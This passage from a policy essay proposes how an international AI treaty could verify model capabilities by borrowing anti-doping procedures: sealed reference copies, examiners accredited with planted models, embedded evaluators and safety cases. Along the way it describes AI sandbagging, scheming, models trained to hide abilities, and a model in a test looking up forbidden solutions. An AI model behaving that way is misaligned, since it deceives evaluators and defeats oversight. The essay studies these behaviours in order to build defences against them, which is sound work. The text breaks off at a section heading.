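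Any inspectorate would need money and staff, which governments can withhold from arms control as easily as from sport. The United States has reportedly limited its funding for two leading non-proliferation agencies (Stricker, 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*). The people best able to examine a model would also have to take a large pay cut to do it. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

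### Secrets that travel with the evidence

Even if the money and staff were available, governments might still refuse inspection because of what inspectors would learn. Daley takes this argument from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who used it to explain why arms control is so rare. A government needs enough access to be sure its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. Agreement is possible only if some level of access both reassures one side and is tolerable to the other.

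In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and they disagreed about other matters too. The treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were hard to distinguish from earthquakes.

The problem is worse where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, whereas a missile silo has one obvious purpose. A large cluster of AI chips may serve a chatbot company, a hospital and an intelligence agency on the same day. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed below a limit could also learn how many chips work, how fast the country could mobilise them and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

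Daley thinks better technology may not remove this conflict. Software that finds a hidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking reports, including old ones that a rival has stored. A government that fears this will release less data. Its rival will then be less certain and demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid. Domestic opponents of a treaty can add to the pressure by presenting every possible evasion as proof that the treaty can't be verified.

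Inspectors could collect less by using cryptographic proofs and confidential computing, which can answer one agreed question while hiding most other information. Daley proposes that the inspected country should be able to check what left the building. He cites an experiment that measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but acknowledges that nobody has shown this would work across a whole treaty against a hostile government. A proof limits only what its own output reveals, and a rival can combine that output with satellite images, hiring records and electricity use to learn more.

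Another reply is that governments can tolerate some uncertainty, because they only need to catch violations large enough to matter, and early enough to respond. Before either side commits to a position, joint experiments could establish how large a violation must be to matter. Scientists from several countries spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later used much of their work in the treaty that banned all nuclear tests. Similar work on AI would have to move much faster.

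The replies are strongest if both governments mainly want to avoid being surprised. If one government believes that a short lead in AI would become permanent, it will value secrecy more than reassurance, and no reduction in leaks is likely to persuade it. Daley acknowledges this, and his essay assumes that the two countries want a bargain and asks only how to verify it. The disagreement therefore depends at least as much on how decisive a lead in AI would be as on cryptography.

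### Arms inspectors cannot measure capability either

Even if a government admitted inspectors, it would be unclear what they should measure. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent thirteen years outside a Soviet missile factory, checking that no banned SS-20 missiles left it. Inspectors could also tell some missile types apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable physical measurement that experts on all sides would accept.

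Supporters of the arms-control view usually respond by proposing to count chips or arithmetic operations. Daley defends this as an early warning for large training runs but says that it does not measure capability. Even a finished model can gain abilities by running longer on each answer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that research on new methods is harder to detect because it needs relatively few chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that earlier proposals did not establish at what point enforcement becomes infeasible as violations require less computing power.

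Arms control is therefore a more realistic guide than anti-doping to how governments respond to an unwelcome finding, but it offers no better way to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. On the selective view, states might accept a binding answer to a narrow technical question while keeping control of the consequences, which is possible but untested. The Russian case shows that a state that controls the evidence may alter it before anyone can answer the question.

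### A dispute that states can afford to lose

Governments could test that prediction with old models. The United States and China would each deposit several models that no longer matter to their security, and jointly chosen examiners would decide which ones exceeded a set score. Both would promise beforehand to accept the findings. Each finding against a country would carry a small penalty, such as a payment into a research fund. Later rounds would use newer models and heavier penalties, such as a 30-day delay to a release.

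If a government rejected even findings that carried little consequence, the arms-control view would be right about technical questions as well as penalties. If both governments accepted the findings but resisted as the penalties grew, that would support borrowing only parts of the anti-doping system. Compliance with a severe penalty on a current model would be the first good evidence that the whole system could transfer. A government might behave well in early rounds only to build trust before cheating, so the trial would have to continue until a government had something to gain by cheating.

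Historians could also compare how often states obeyed binding rulings in cases with different stakes, such as trade disputes and border arbitrations. They would have to allow for governments usually submitting only disputes they can bear to lose, so the record overstates how willing they are to obey rulings.

Sport will provide some evidence sooner. WADA's rule for host countries takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Los Angeles Games will show whether the American authorities follow a rule they opposed. If they don't, the Salt Lake City contract gives the IOC a penalty it could actually impose on a powerful state.

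## Anti-doping procedures that could work for AI after changes

A government that will not submit to a tribunal could still accept some of the procedures that make a tribunal's findings believable. Eight of these procedures are worth adapting for AI, though unannounced testing would have to change so much that little more than its purpose would stay the same.

### A sealed copy and a second examination

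The B sample protects an athlete against a mix-up or contamination in the first analysis. The AI counterpart is a reference copy of the model, which the developer would deposit with its fingerprints before testing starts. The deposit should also include the standing instructions, the filters and a version of the model without safeguards.

Examiners can test a model hundreds of times without using it up, as they would a urine sample. But sealing the weights does not standardise the testing effort, so the parties also need a written elicitation protocol. It should set the least effort examiners must make before they report a model as below the threshold, and the most help they may give before a success stops counting as the model's own.

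A different laboratory should carry out the second examination, since a laboratory that repeats its own prompts will probably miss whatever it missed the first time. Anti-doping already switches laboratories in unusual cases. Under WADA's *2027 International Standard for Laboratories* (2026), an athlete may request the B analysis after WADA has suspended the laboratory that tested the A sample. In some of these cases, both bottles go to another laboratory, which repeats the A analysis and also performs the B analysis.

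Custody of the reference copy is the hardest part. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call data centres that every party trusts not to leak secrets "a tall order". They also consider secure enclaves, but warn that existing AI chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. They suggest that physical inspection can often make up for immature technology. For a reference copy, that could mean guards from both sides and a computer with no outside connection.

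The developer could encrypt the copy and share control of the key. If the developer and the inspectorate each held half the key and both halves were needed, the developer could block any test by withholding its half. If any two of three holders could open the copy, the developer could not block a test alone, but it would have to trust the other two not to steal the model. A treaty could require both halves and treat the developer's refusal to provide its half as a violation, like an athlete's refusal to be tested.

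No developer appears to have made a deposit of this kind. OpenMined's confidential-computing pilot with AISI and Anthropic comes closest.

### Accrediting examiners with planted models

WADA's laboratories must first meet ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard for testing laboratories of all kinds. Accreditation covers only specified tests. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for the anti-doping laboratory at King's College London lists the types of substance it may test for and the methods it may use. An AI examiner could likewise be accredited for hacking tests but not for biology tests.

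To gain and keep their accreditation, laboratories need satisfactory results on urine and blood samples that WADA regularly sends them (Meija, Possolo and colleagues, 2024, *New statistical framework for interlaboratory evaluation of anti-doping testing results by WADA*). In a blind round, the laboratory knows it is being tested but does not know what the samples contain. In a double-blind round, it does not know it is being tested. According to AIMS, an alliance of international sports federations, WADA has run double-blind rounds for more than ten years. Anti-doping organisations include these samples in their ordinary deliveries, and the laboratory cannot tell them from an athlete's.

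A laboratory receives penalty points for mistakes, and WADA can bar it from testing for one class of substances, suspend it or revoke its accreditation. If WADA provisionally suspends a laboratory while seeking to revoke its accreditation, disciplinary proceedings should take place within 45 days. The laboratory can appeal a revocation to CAS.

To test AI examiners, organisers would plant models whose abilities they already know, like the five in the sandbagging experiment. They would count false alarms as well as misses, because an examiner who called every model dangerous would never miss a dangerous one.

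Double-blind rounds would be especially useful because examiners will work harder on a model if they know their accreditation depends on it. They would be difficult to arrange, since there are so few frontier developers that an experienced examiner may recognise a model by its style. A planted model would therefore have to closely resemble a current one. The inspectorate could make it by briefly training a deposited reference copy to hide an ability, so that the developer would not know which laboratory had received the altered version.

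A laboratory that found the hidden ability in all ten planted models could still have a miss rate of up to 26%, with 95% confidence. To show that it misses fewer than 10%, it would need to find the ability in 29 models without a miss. At several days of work per model, that would take a large part of a laboratory's year, so accreditation would be based on limited evidence at first. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that any new standards body state plainly that its early evaluations carry only provisional confidence. Even a perfect record would be evidence only that the laboratory can find the kinds of ability the organisers had planted.

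### Publishing the limit while hiding the tasks

An athlete can look up what the rules forbid. Under the 2027 Code, WADA must send proposed changes to the Prohibited List to governments and sports bodies for comment. A new List normally takes effect three months after publication. A similar rule would have narrowed the Fable 5 dispute.

An AI inspectorate could publish the passing score, the number of tasks, the permitted tools, the computing budget and the allowance for error. It would have to keep the tasks themselves secret, because a developer who saw them could train its model to pass or fail them. The inspectorate could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole task pool beforehand, to prove that it had not swapped in harder tasks after learning whose model was under test. It could also release a few retired tasks to show developers what to expect.

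Three months is a long notice period in AI. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 68% in three months. The inspectorate would need a faster procedure for urgent changes, perhaps one that applies them only to models that developers have not yet submitted.

WADA's Monitoring Program would also transfer well. WADA tracks some substances that are not on the List to spot patterns of misuse, and an athlete who uses one commits no violation. AI examiners could record how well models do at tasks that have no threshold, such as manipulating people. Negotiators would then have several years of measurements when setting a limit, and developers would have less reason to hide a high score.

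A published limit could still be the wrong one. If the limit were 50% on a published test, for example, a developer could aim for 49% and sell a model about as dangerous as one that scores 51%.

### Records that both sides can check

An anti-doping laboratory's documentation package lets an athlete's experts check the work for mistakes. An AI examiner's package would need the fingerprint of the copy tested, the full elicitation protocol, the software versions and the transcript of every attempt, including failures. It should also list any attempts the examiners excluded and explain why. Without the failed and excluded attempts, the developer could not tell whether the examiners had reported only their best run.

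However, this package would contain the developer's secrets and possibly working instructions for an attack. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings confidential to the company, and classified details of dangerous abilities. In a treaty dispute, the public could see the score and the reasons for the ruling, while a few experts from each side read the transcripts in a secure room. The parties would have to agree on these levels before the first finding, because a government that had just received an unfavorable one would be tempted to classify everything.

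A pilot programme at OpenAI already has rules about what outsiders may publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms that Apollo Research accepted. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

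These terms are better than saying nothing, and a treaty could borrow the rule against removing bad news. But the reader still cannot check the missing evidence, so in a dispute between states, at least one expert from each side would have to see it.

Complete records may not expose deliberate manipulation either. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), auditors with the full records of a piece of research did barely better than chance at telling whether someone had sabotaged it. The parties should therefore use a documentation package to support a repeat test, not to replace it.

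### Keeping the copy for later tests

Anti-doping agencies can retest stored urine and bring a case years later. A cyclist's sample from the 2016 Rio Games later tested positive for a muscle-building drug, according to ITA's *Olympic Games Rio 2016 re-analysis*. An inspectorate could similarly keep reference copies of AI models, along with the software and at least one machine able to run them.

Examiners could retest a model by repeating the original protocol, to check whether the first finding was right, or by using newer tools, to learn what people can do with the model now. A developer should face a penalty only if repeating the original protocol shows that the developer concealed something, since it could not have known about tools that did not yet exist. Results from newer tools could still lead to new duties, such as stronger safeguards or an end to sales.

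If an examiner misses several planted models, the inspectorate should retest the real models that examiner cleared. Anti-doping has a similar procedure. When WADA suspends a laboratory for missing banned substances, and an investigation suggests that the fault affected other samples, both bottles of each stored sample go to another laboratory for further analysis.

The longer a copy is stored, the more chances thieves have to steal it, and a vault holding every leading model would attract intelligence services. The treaty would need a rule for when to destroy old copies, perhaps once freely available models were clearly more capable. If a model's weights were already public, retesting it could only help warn defenders about what attackers might do.

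### Evaluators inside the company

Anti-doping organisations can demand a sample from an athlete at any time and place. Surprise matters because some drugs leave the body within days. Surprise would help an inspector at an AI company less, because staff could switch to another model within minutes and the inspector would need weeks to test anything thoroughly. Under an agreement between states, the host government would also have to let the inspector into the country.

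Outside evaluators working permanently within a company could do the same job better. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) makes such embedded evaluators, with access much like an employee's, one of five elements of his proposed American law. He had first proposed them that September as a voluntary step. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team such access. It also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

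Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators need to be present early in a model's development, since outsiders have often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Such late testing could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company uses and monitors a model internally, which outsiders cannot learn by sending the model questions.

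OpenAI started its own pilot on 16 November with four organisations.

| Organisation | What it examines at OpenAI | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
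| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

The pilot falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

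Those limits would matter in a capability dispute, because an employee who knew about a stronger, undeclared model would be unlikely to mention it in front of a manager. The OpenAI pilot focuses on misbehaviour and safeguards, so it is only indirect evidence about whether embedded evaluators could tell if a model had crossed a capability threshold. But Apollo Research did secure the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and a visiting inspector would need the same right.

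Neither company's arrangement could go into a treaty unchanged. The United States would not let Chinese officials work inside OpenAI with employee-like access, and China would refuse American officials the same access to its own developers. Inspectors with a narrower job might be acceptable, like the Americans stationed outside the Soviet missile factory. A small team from a third country could choose random dates during training on which the developer had to deposit the current version of its model. The developer would know that the team was there but not which versions it would take, which would restore some of the surprise.

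This team could still miss a project in another building, and the host government could expel it. Team members who share an office with the staff they are checking may also come to trust them too much. Rotating the team every few months would reduce that risk, but it would also remove people who had learned how the company works.

### Restrictions while a case is open

Under *Article 7* of the Sport Integrity Commission's anti-doping rules for New Zealand, an athlete can challenge a provisional suspension through a fast procedure and then appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). The suspension protects other competitors, and the quick challenge limits the harm to an innocent athlete.

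A procedure for AI needs both a restriction and a hearing. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic faced the restriction but got no hearing. Some proposals have the opposite weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises one under which the government must test a model before release but cannot block the release. If the testers miss a deadline, the developer may release the model. The rule would therefore depend on the agency having enough staff, and a developer could benefit from slowing the testers down.

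Under a treaty, a restriction should begin only after an accredited laboratory reports a score above a published limit. The restriction's severity should depend on the score, as under the two decision limits worked out earlier.

A hearing should follow within about two weeks. At the current rate of progress, the best models would handle tasks roughly 8% longer by then. After 45 days, the time WADA allows for a provisionally suspended laboratory, they would handle tasks about 30% longer. Two weeks is long enough to rerun a test that takes a day or two, but not to repeat a trial like Hong and colleagues' biology experiment.

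The treaty must also specify what happens if the panel misses its deadline. The restriction could lapse for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer can still withdraw it. A restriction on publishing weights should continue until the panel rules, because nobody can recall them once they are published. Extending the restriction would give the inspectorate less reason to hurry, and a developer that lost months to the inspectorate's delays would have a fair claim to compensation.

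These procedures would not stop a state from ignoring the restriction, but they would make its refusal obvious, because other governments would know what the rules required and when.

### Who tests and who decides

In a doping case, one body orders the test, a laboratory analyses the sample and a panel decides. The Fable 5 dispute had no such separation of roles, and companies' own safety frameworks have none either.

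Separating the roles is hard, and removing one interested party does little good if another takes over its work. Sport Resolutions (2026) reports that when WADA proposed to stop host countries' agencies from choosing whom to test, Sara Carter, the White House's drug policy director, objected that this would leave more testing to sports federations and the private organisations they hire. She thought their conflicts of interest were even stronger.

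The people who write the AI tests, those who run them and those who judge the results should answer to different bodies. Nguyen and colleagues would also tie companies' funding commitments to model access, including access to models that only employees use, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

Anthropic has suggested a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies, to stop companies from shopping for lenient ones, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic also says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

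There are few qualified experts, which limits what these rules can achieve. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. But a strict ban on past contact with the companies could produce a panel that does not understand the evidence.

A practical compromise would let examiners testify but not vote. Panel members could come mainly from countries without a leading developer, and would decide only whether the model exceeded the published limit under the agreed protocol. They would need a scientific adviser who had not written or run the tests. Governments would still influence the appointments, so each side should be able to reject a few candidates without giving a reason.

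### A dispute between two laboratories

Suppose a treaty sets a threshold of 50% on a secret pool of hacking tasks and uses two of the limits calculated earlier. If a model scores above 31.6%, its developer must protect the weights better and accept further tests. The developer may not release the model if it scores above 68.4%.

The inspectorate assigns two accredited laboratories to the same reference copy. Each draws 100 tasks at random. The first reports 55%, which would allow a release, and the second reports 72%, which would forbid it.

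The examiners first check whether chance could explain the 17-point gap. The standard error of the difference is √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 100 + 0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 100), or about 6.7 percentage points, and the gap is about 2.5 times that. Two laboratories bringing out the same level of ability would differ by this much only about once in ninety comparisons, so these two probably did something differently.

The release stays on hold while the laboratories exchange their protocols and records. Averaging their results would give 63.5% and let the developer release the model, but if one laboratory had tested less well, the developer would benefit from that laboratory's weaker testing.

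Suppose both laboratories stayed between the treaty's floor and ceiling, but the first laboratory's software deleted the model's early notes during long tasks, so the model kept repeating work and ran out of time. The laboratory fixes the software and reruns the test on 100 new tasks, so that an unlucky draw of tasks does not affect both of its results. The model now scores 70%.

Reviewers who work for neither laboratory then check the transcripts for cheating. In the second laboratory's test, they find that the model looked up published solutions to three tasks, which the rules forbid. The laboratory blocks access to the published solutions and repeats the three tasks, and the model solves two of them within the rules.

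| Stage | First laboratory | Second laboratory | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 55% | 72% | The release stays on hold and the laboratories exchange protocols |
| First laboratory's rerun | 70% | 72% | The higher result has held up on new tasks |
| Check for cheating | 70% | 71% | The panel rules that the model has crossed the threshold |

The panel uses 71%, the higher valid result. In doping, a case goes to a hearing if the B sample confirms the A sample, as SEARADO's *Adverse Analytical Finding (AAF)* explains, and a negative B analysis makes the whole test negative. Both bottles hold the same urine, and the laboratory looks for the same substance in each. If it appears in only one, contamination or a mix-up is a likely explanation, so the negative result casts doubt on the positive one.

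A high capability score casts more doubt on a low one than the reverse, because weak elicitation can make a capable model score 55% but cannot make a weak model solve 71 difficult tasks by permitted means. The first laboratory measured what its own software could get out of the model, and better software got more. Anyone trying to misuse the model would also look for the better software.

If the highest result counts, a government could keep ordering tests until one came out high by luck. With a limit of 58.2%, which allows only for sampling error, a model with a true success rate of exactly 50% has about a 5% chance of exceeding the limit in one test. The chance of at least one such result is about 10% with two tests and 40% with ten. The treaty should therefore fix the number of laboratories in advance and require another laboratory to reproduce any high result on new tasks. With two laboratories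 and one rerun, the chance of a false finding falls to about 0.5%.

The second laboratory's finding needed confirmation, as an A sample does. The difference is that the first laboratory's original 55% could not end the case, because it came from a weaker test. Only a failure to reproduce the higher score under the better protocol would have counted against the second laboratory's finding.

If the rerun had produced 57%, the panel could not have relied on the 72% result. The second laboratory might have given the model help that its records did not show, or the first might have lacked a skill that nobody had written down. The inspectorate would then assign a third laboratory. In the meantime, the developer would have to keep the extra protection on the weights, since even 57% is well above the lower limit.

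## Anti-doping procedures that fail when applied to AI

The panel in that example had to work out which laboratory had tested the model properly, whereas a doping panel starts by presuming the laboratory was right. That presumption, strict liability, fixed bans and a final court of appeal let sports bodies decide most cases without reopening the science or the rules. Treaty negotiators would have good reason to want all four, but none would currently work for AI without large changes.

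### Presuming that the laboratory is right

Panels presume that an accredited laboratory followed the required standard, and that its methods are valid if they have been either approved by WADA or peer reviewed. WADA wants the same burdens of proof everywhere, so the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 3*, which applies in New Zealand, repeats both presumptions almost word for word.

Without them, every athlete could challenge the validity of mass spectrometry again, and a small national agency would have to pay experts to defend it each time. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem on a larger scale. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could dispute every prompt and scoring rule until its model was obsolete.

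The presumption is reasonable in sport because competent laboratories that apply a validated method to the same urine get the same answer. AI examiners cannot yet promise such consistent results. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that nobody knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. They also cite a warning from the UK's AISI that its tests could not certify a system as safe. Their review dates from March 2025, but the sandbagging experiment later that year gave little reason for more confidence.

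A developer would also lack a fair way to rebut the presumption. An athlete can point to a departure from the laboratory standard, but a developer cannot do the same if no detailed standard exists for eliciting a model's abilities. A panel could let the developer challenge any choice the testers made, but the presumption would then give the test results almost no protection.

In a doping case, the presumption supports a positive finding. An AI examiner might want it to cover negative findings too, but those are the most likely to be wrong when testing is weak.

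A treaty could start with a much narrower presumption, that an accredited laboratory tested the right copy of the model and kept complete records. Model fingerprints and locked rooms can support this presumption even while methods for eliciting a model's abilities are immature. Panels could presume a testing method valid once several laboratories had used it independently, got matching results and found the abilities that organisers had planted. Hacking tests that a program can score would probably meet this standard years before tests of biological uplift.

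### Who has to prove what

If examiners can't rely on a presumption, a treaty could make the developer prove that its model is below the threshold. Miotti and Wasil would similarly require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". But Scholefield and colleagues describe Righetti as assuming that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, which is why he wants tests that would plainly persuade the public.

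Their position needs justification, since anti-doping organisations normally have to prove a violation. One justification is that the developer holds the evidence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this argument from Judge Christopher Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice and applies it to AI. When New Zealand asked the court in 1995 to re-examine French nuclear testing in the South Pacific, Weeramantry argued that a country threatened with irreversible damage may be unable to prove the danger, because the party causing it has most of the information.

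Weeramantry's reasoning fits AI well, but it has little legal authority. He was dissenting, and in a 2010 dispute over a pulp mill the court held that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof. A treaty would therefore have to reverse the burden explicitly.

Sport already places one burden of proof on the person likely to know the facts. The Code sets a four-year ban for the most serious substances, and an athlete can normally reduce it to two years only by showing how the drug entered their body and that they did not take it intentionally. The organisation has the laboratory result, but the athlete knows what they ate and which pills they took.

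### How a safety case would carry the burden

A developer would probably try to meet its burden of proof with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for cars, medical systems and high-rise buildings, and keep them up to date for as long as the system is in use.

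In Goemans and colleagues' template for arguing about a model's hacking abilities, the developer starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then breaks that claim into scenarios that each name an attacker, a method and a target. In one scenario, the model lets a person without technical expertise attack critical infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice in cybersecurity could. The developer looks first at the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

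Next, the developer chooses test tasks for each scenario and gives evidence that they are a good substitute for the real attack. It then reports the model's results, defends the testing and lists possible flaws in its argument, which safety engineers call defeaters. To cover attacks nobody has thought of, the developer promises to monitor how people use the model and revise the case if a new kind of attack appears. That promise is weaker if the developer publishes the weights, so Goemans and colleagues say the case then needs more foresight.

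This structure would help a panel by letting the parties identify the claim they disagree about. It would also show how much doubt can build up. Suppose the panel is 90% confident in each of four claims: that the scenarios cover the main dangers, that the tasks represent them, that the testers brought out the model's full ability, and that they scored its answers correctly. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all four claims are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. It could range from 60% to 90%, depending on how much the doubts overlap. Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical risk threshold because they think nobody can yet evaluate one reliably, so a real panel would have to judge the claims in words.

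Scher and Thiergart describe how an international body could approve or reject safety cases under a treaty. A developer might need one case for using a model in its own research and another for selling access to the public. Inspectors would then have to check that the developer was doing what its case described. Until better technology exists, they might have to read the company's code. Governments would also need their own experts to judge the cases, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, so putting the burden on developers would not save governments that expense.

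### Can anyone prove an absence?

Developers can object that this burden is impossible to meet, because no number of failed tests proves that a model lacks an ability. A review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro gives this objection considerable support. DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It said a model would need to understand its own situation and match the best humans at avoiding detection to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not meet both conditions.

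In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) asked how much more likely DeepMind's test results would be if the model lacked each ability needed for scheming than if it had it. The results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on the tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging, or made clear whether "the model" included the tools and memory it might have when deployed.

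The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires such skill at avoiding detection. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument but could not tell whether the company had used it to make a deployment decision or only as research. If it was only research, they held it to a stricter standard than it needed to meet, but a treaty panel would have to apply a similar one.

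Athletes sometimes have to prove a negative, so the objection goes too far if it means that nobody should ever have to. *Rethinking the Burden of Proof for 'Not Intentional' Doping Cases* describes a CAS case in which the Japanese athlete Masaki Toyoda proved that he had not doped intentionally, although he couldn't establish where the drug came from. The 2027 Code allows this only in exceptional cases, through what WADA calls the "narrowest of corridors". The athlete needs reliable scientific evidence, such as a pattern of breakdown products in the urine that doesn't fit deliberate doping, and a history of negative tests is not enough.

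A developer whose only evidence is a long list of evaluations that its model failed is in much the same position as an athlete with a clean testing history. The athlete's scientific evidence is stronger because chemists know how the body breaks down a drug. AI researchers have no comparable theory that would let them inspect a model's weights and rule out an ability. If they developed one, it could be reasonable to require a developer to prove that its model lacks an ability.

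For now, the developer could base its safety case mainly on monitoring and other controls instead of on the model's inability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks DeepMind's case in this way. Many of the open doubts, such as whether the model recognised the tests, would defeat an argument from inability alone but weaken the reworked case much less. The paper says there is a strong case for removing the inability argument altogether.

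A treaty could offer developers the same choice. They could argue that a model is below the threshold, or concede that it may be above and show that their controls are adequate. Many developers would probably concede, since they could then release a useful model without having to prove that it is below the threshold, which is impossible. Conceding is less reassuring between rival states, because a government that wants to use a dangerous ability can order its own developer to switch the controls off.

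For now, it therefore makes most sense to require developers to show that they tested thoroughly and disclosed everything. If a developer fails to do so, the panel could require stronger protection for the weights and more tests, without finding that the model is dangerous. Even this would take time. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months for one round of review. Six people working full time could do that in roughly three weeks, so developers would have to submit their cases well before the planned release.

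### Strict liability for what a test reveals

Strict liability means sports bodies don't have to prove what an athlete was thinking, which is nearly impossible, but it can be harsh. Stanford Law School's *Analyzing Doping, Enhanced Sport, and Enterprise Responsibility* describes how East German doctors and coaches gave athletes a steroid without telling them what it was, and argues that teams, promoters and federations should bear more of the responsibility for risks they help create.

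That argument seems to favour strict liability for AI, because a developer creates the risk and profits from it. Even if a dangerous ability appears unexpectedly, the developer is better placed than anyone else to look for it. A regulator would have little chance of proving that the developer meant the model to have it.

A developer runs many of the tests that would reveal a violation, so it can make them less sensitive, which an athlete cannot do to a laboratory's analysis. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model has a banned ability, and that a positive finding would cost its developer $1 billion in penalties and delay. Thorough tests would detect the ability 90% of the time if it were present, and weak tests 20% of the time. The expected cost is 0.3 × 0.9 × $1 billion, or $270 million, with thorough tests and $60 million with weak ones. Weak tests would therefore save the developer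 $210 million on average, plus whatever it saved on the testing itself.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that companies already design their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch, not to find as many failures as possible. The paper argues mostly from incentives and doesn't measure how often this happens. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points to evidence from cyber insurance, where companies and their lawyers have suppressed investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The setting is different, but those companies faced a similar choice between learning from an investigation and avoiding liability.

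Lawmakers could instead hold developers strictly liable for harm their models cause. Developers would then have a reason to find dangers early, since ignorance would not reduce the damages owed. This could work for ordinary accidents, but the damage from an engineered pandemic would exceed any company's assets, and developers would be held liable only after the event the threshold was supposed to prevent.

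### Punishing weak testing instead

A better rule would punish inadequate testing and concealment, while an honest discovery would trigger only protective duties. Sport also punishes concealment. An athlete who evades or tampers with a test normally receives the same four-year ban as one who tests positive for the most serious substances, so hiding offers no advantage. If the athlete tampers with the process during a case, the Code treats that as a separate violation and adds a second ban to the first.

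To copy this, a treaty would first need to set a written minimum for testing, like the one in the elicitation protocol described earlier. A panel could then hold a company strictly liable for failing to run a required test, because whether it ran the test is much easier to determine than what its model can do. Concealment would carry a heavier penalty but require proof of intent.

Outside examiners would also have to repeat a random selection of the developer's tests. In the example above, if they caught weak testing half the time, the fine would have to exceed $420 million to remove the $210 million advantage. The rule would be easier to enforce if honest discoveries cost developers less. If an honest discovery cost only $200 million in extra precautions, the advantage of weak testing would shrink to $42 million, and a fine above $84 million would be enough.

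The Code contains other incentives worth copying. An athlete who confesses before receiving notice of a test, when there is no other reliable evidence, can have the ban cut by up to half. An athlete who helps expose others can have up to three-quarters of the ban suspended. The Code also sets a ban of at least two years for retaliating against someone who reports a violation in good faith. Engineers who know their company skipped a test would need similar protection.

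Developers might still stop looking once they had met the written minimum. Examiners could reduce this problem by adding unannounced tests, and they would also have to update the minimum often. If independent laboratories could one day test every important model reliably, the developer's own tests would matter much less, and strict liability for a positive finding would become reasonable.

### Bans of a fixed length

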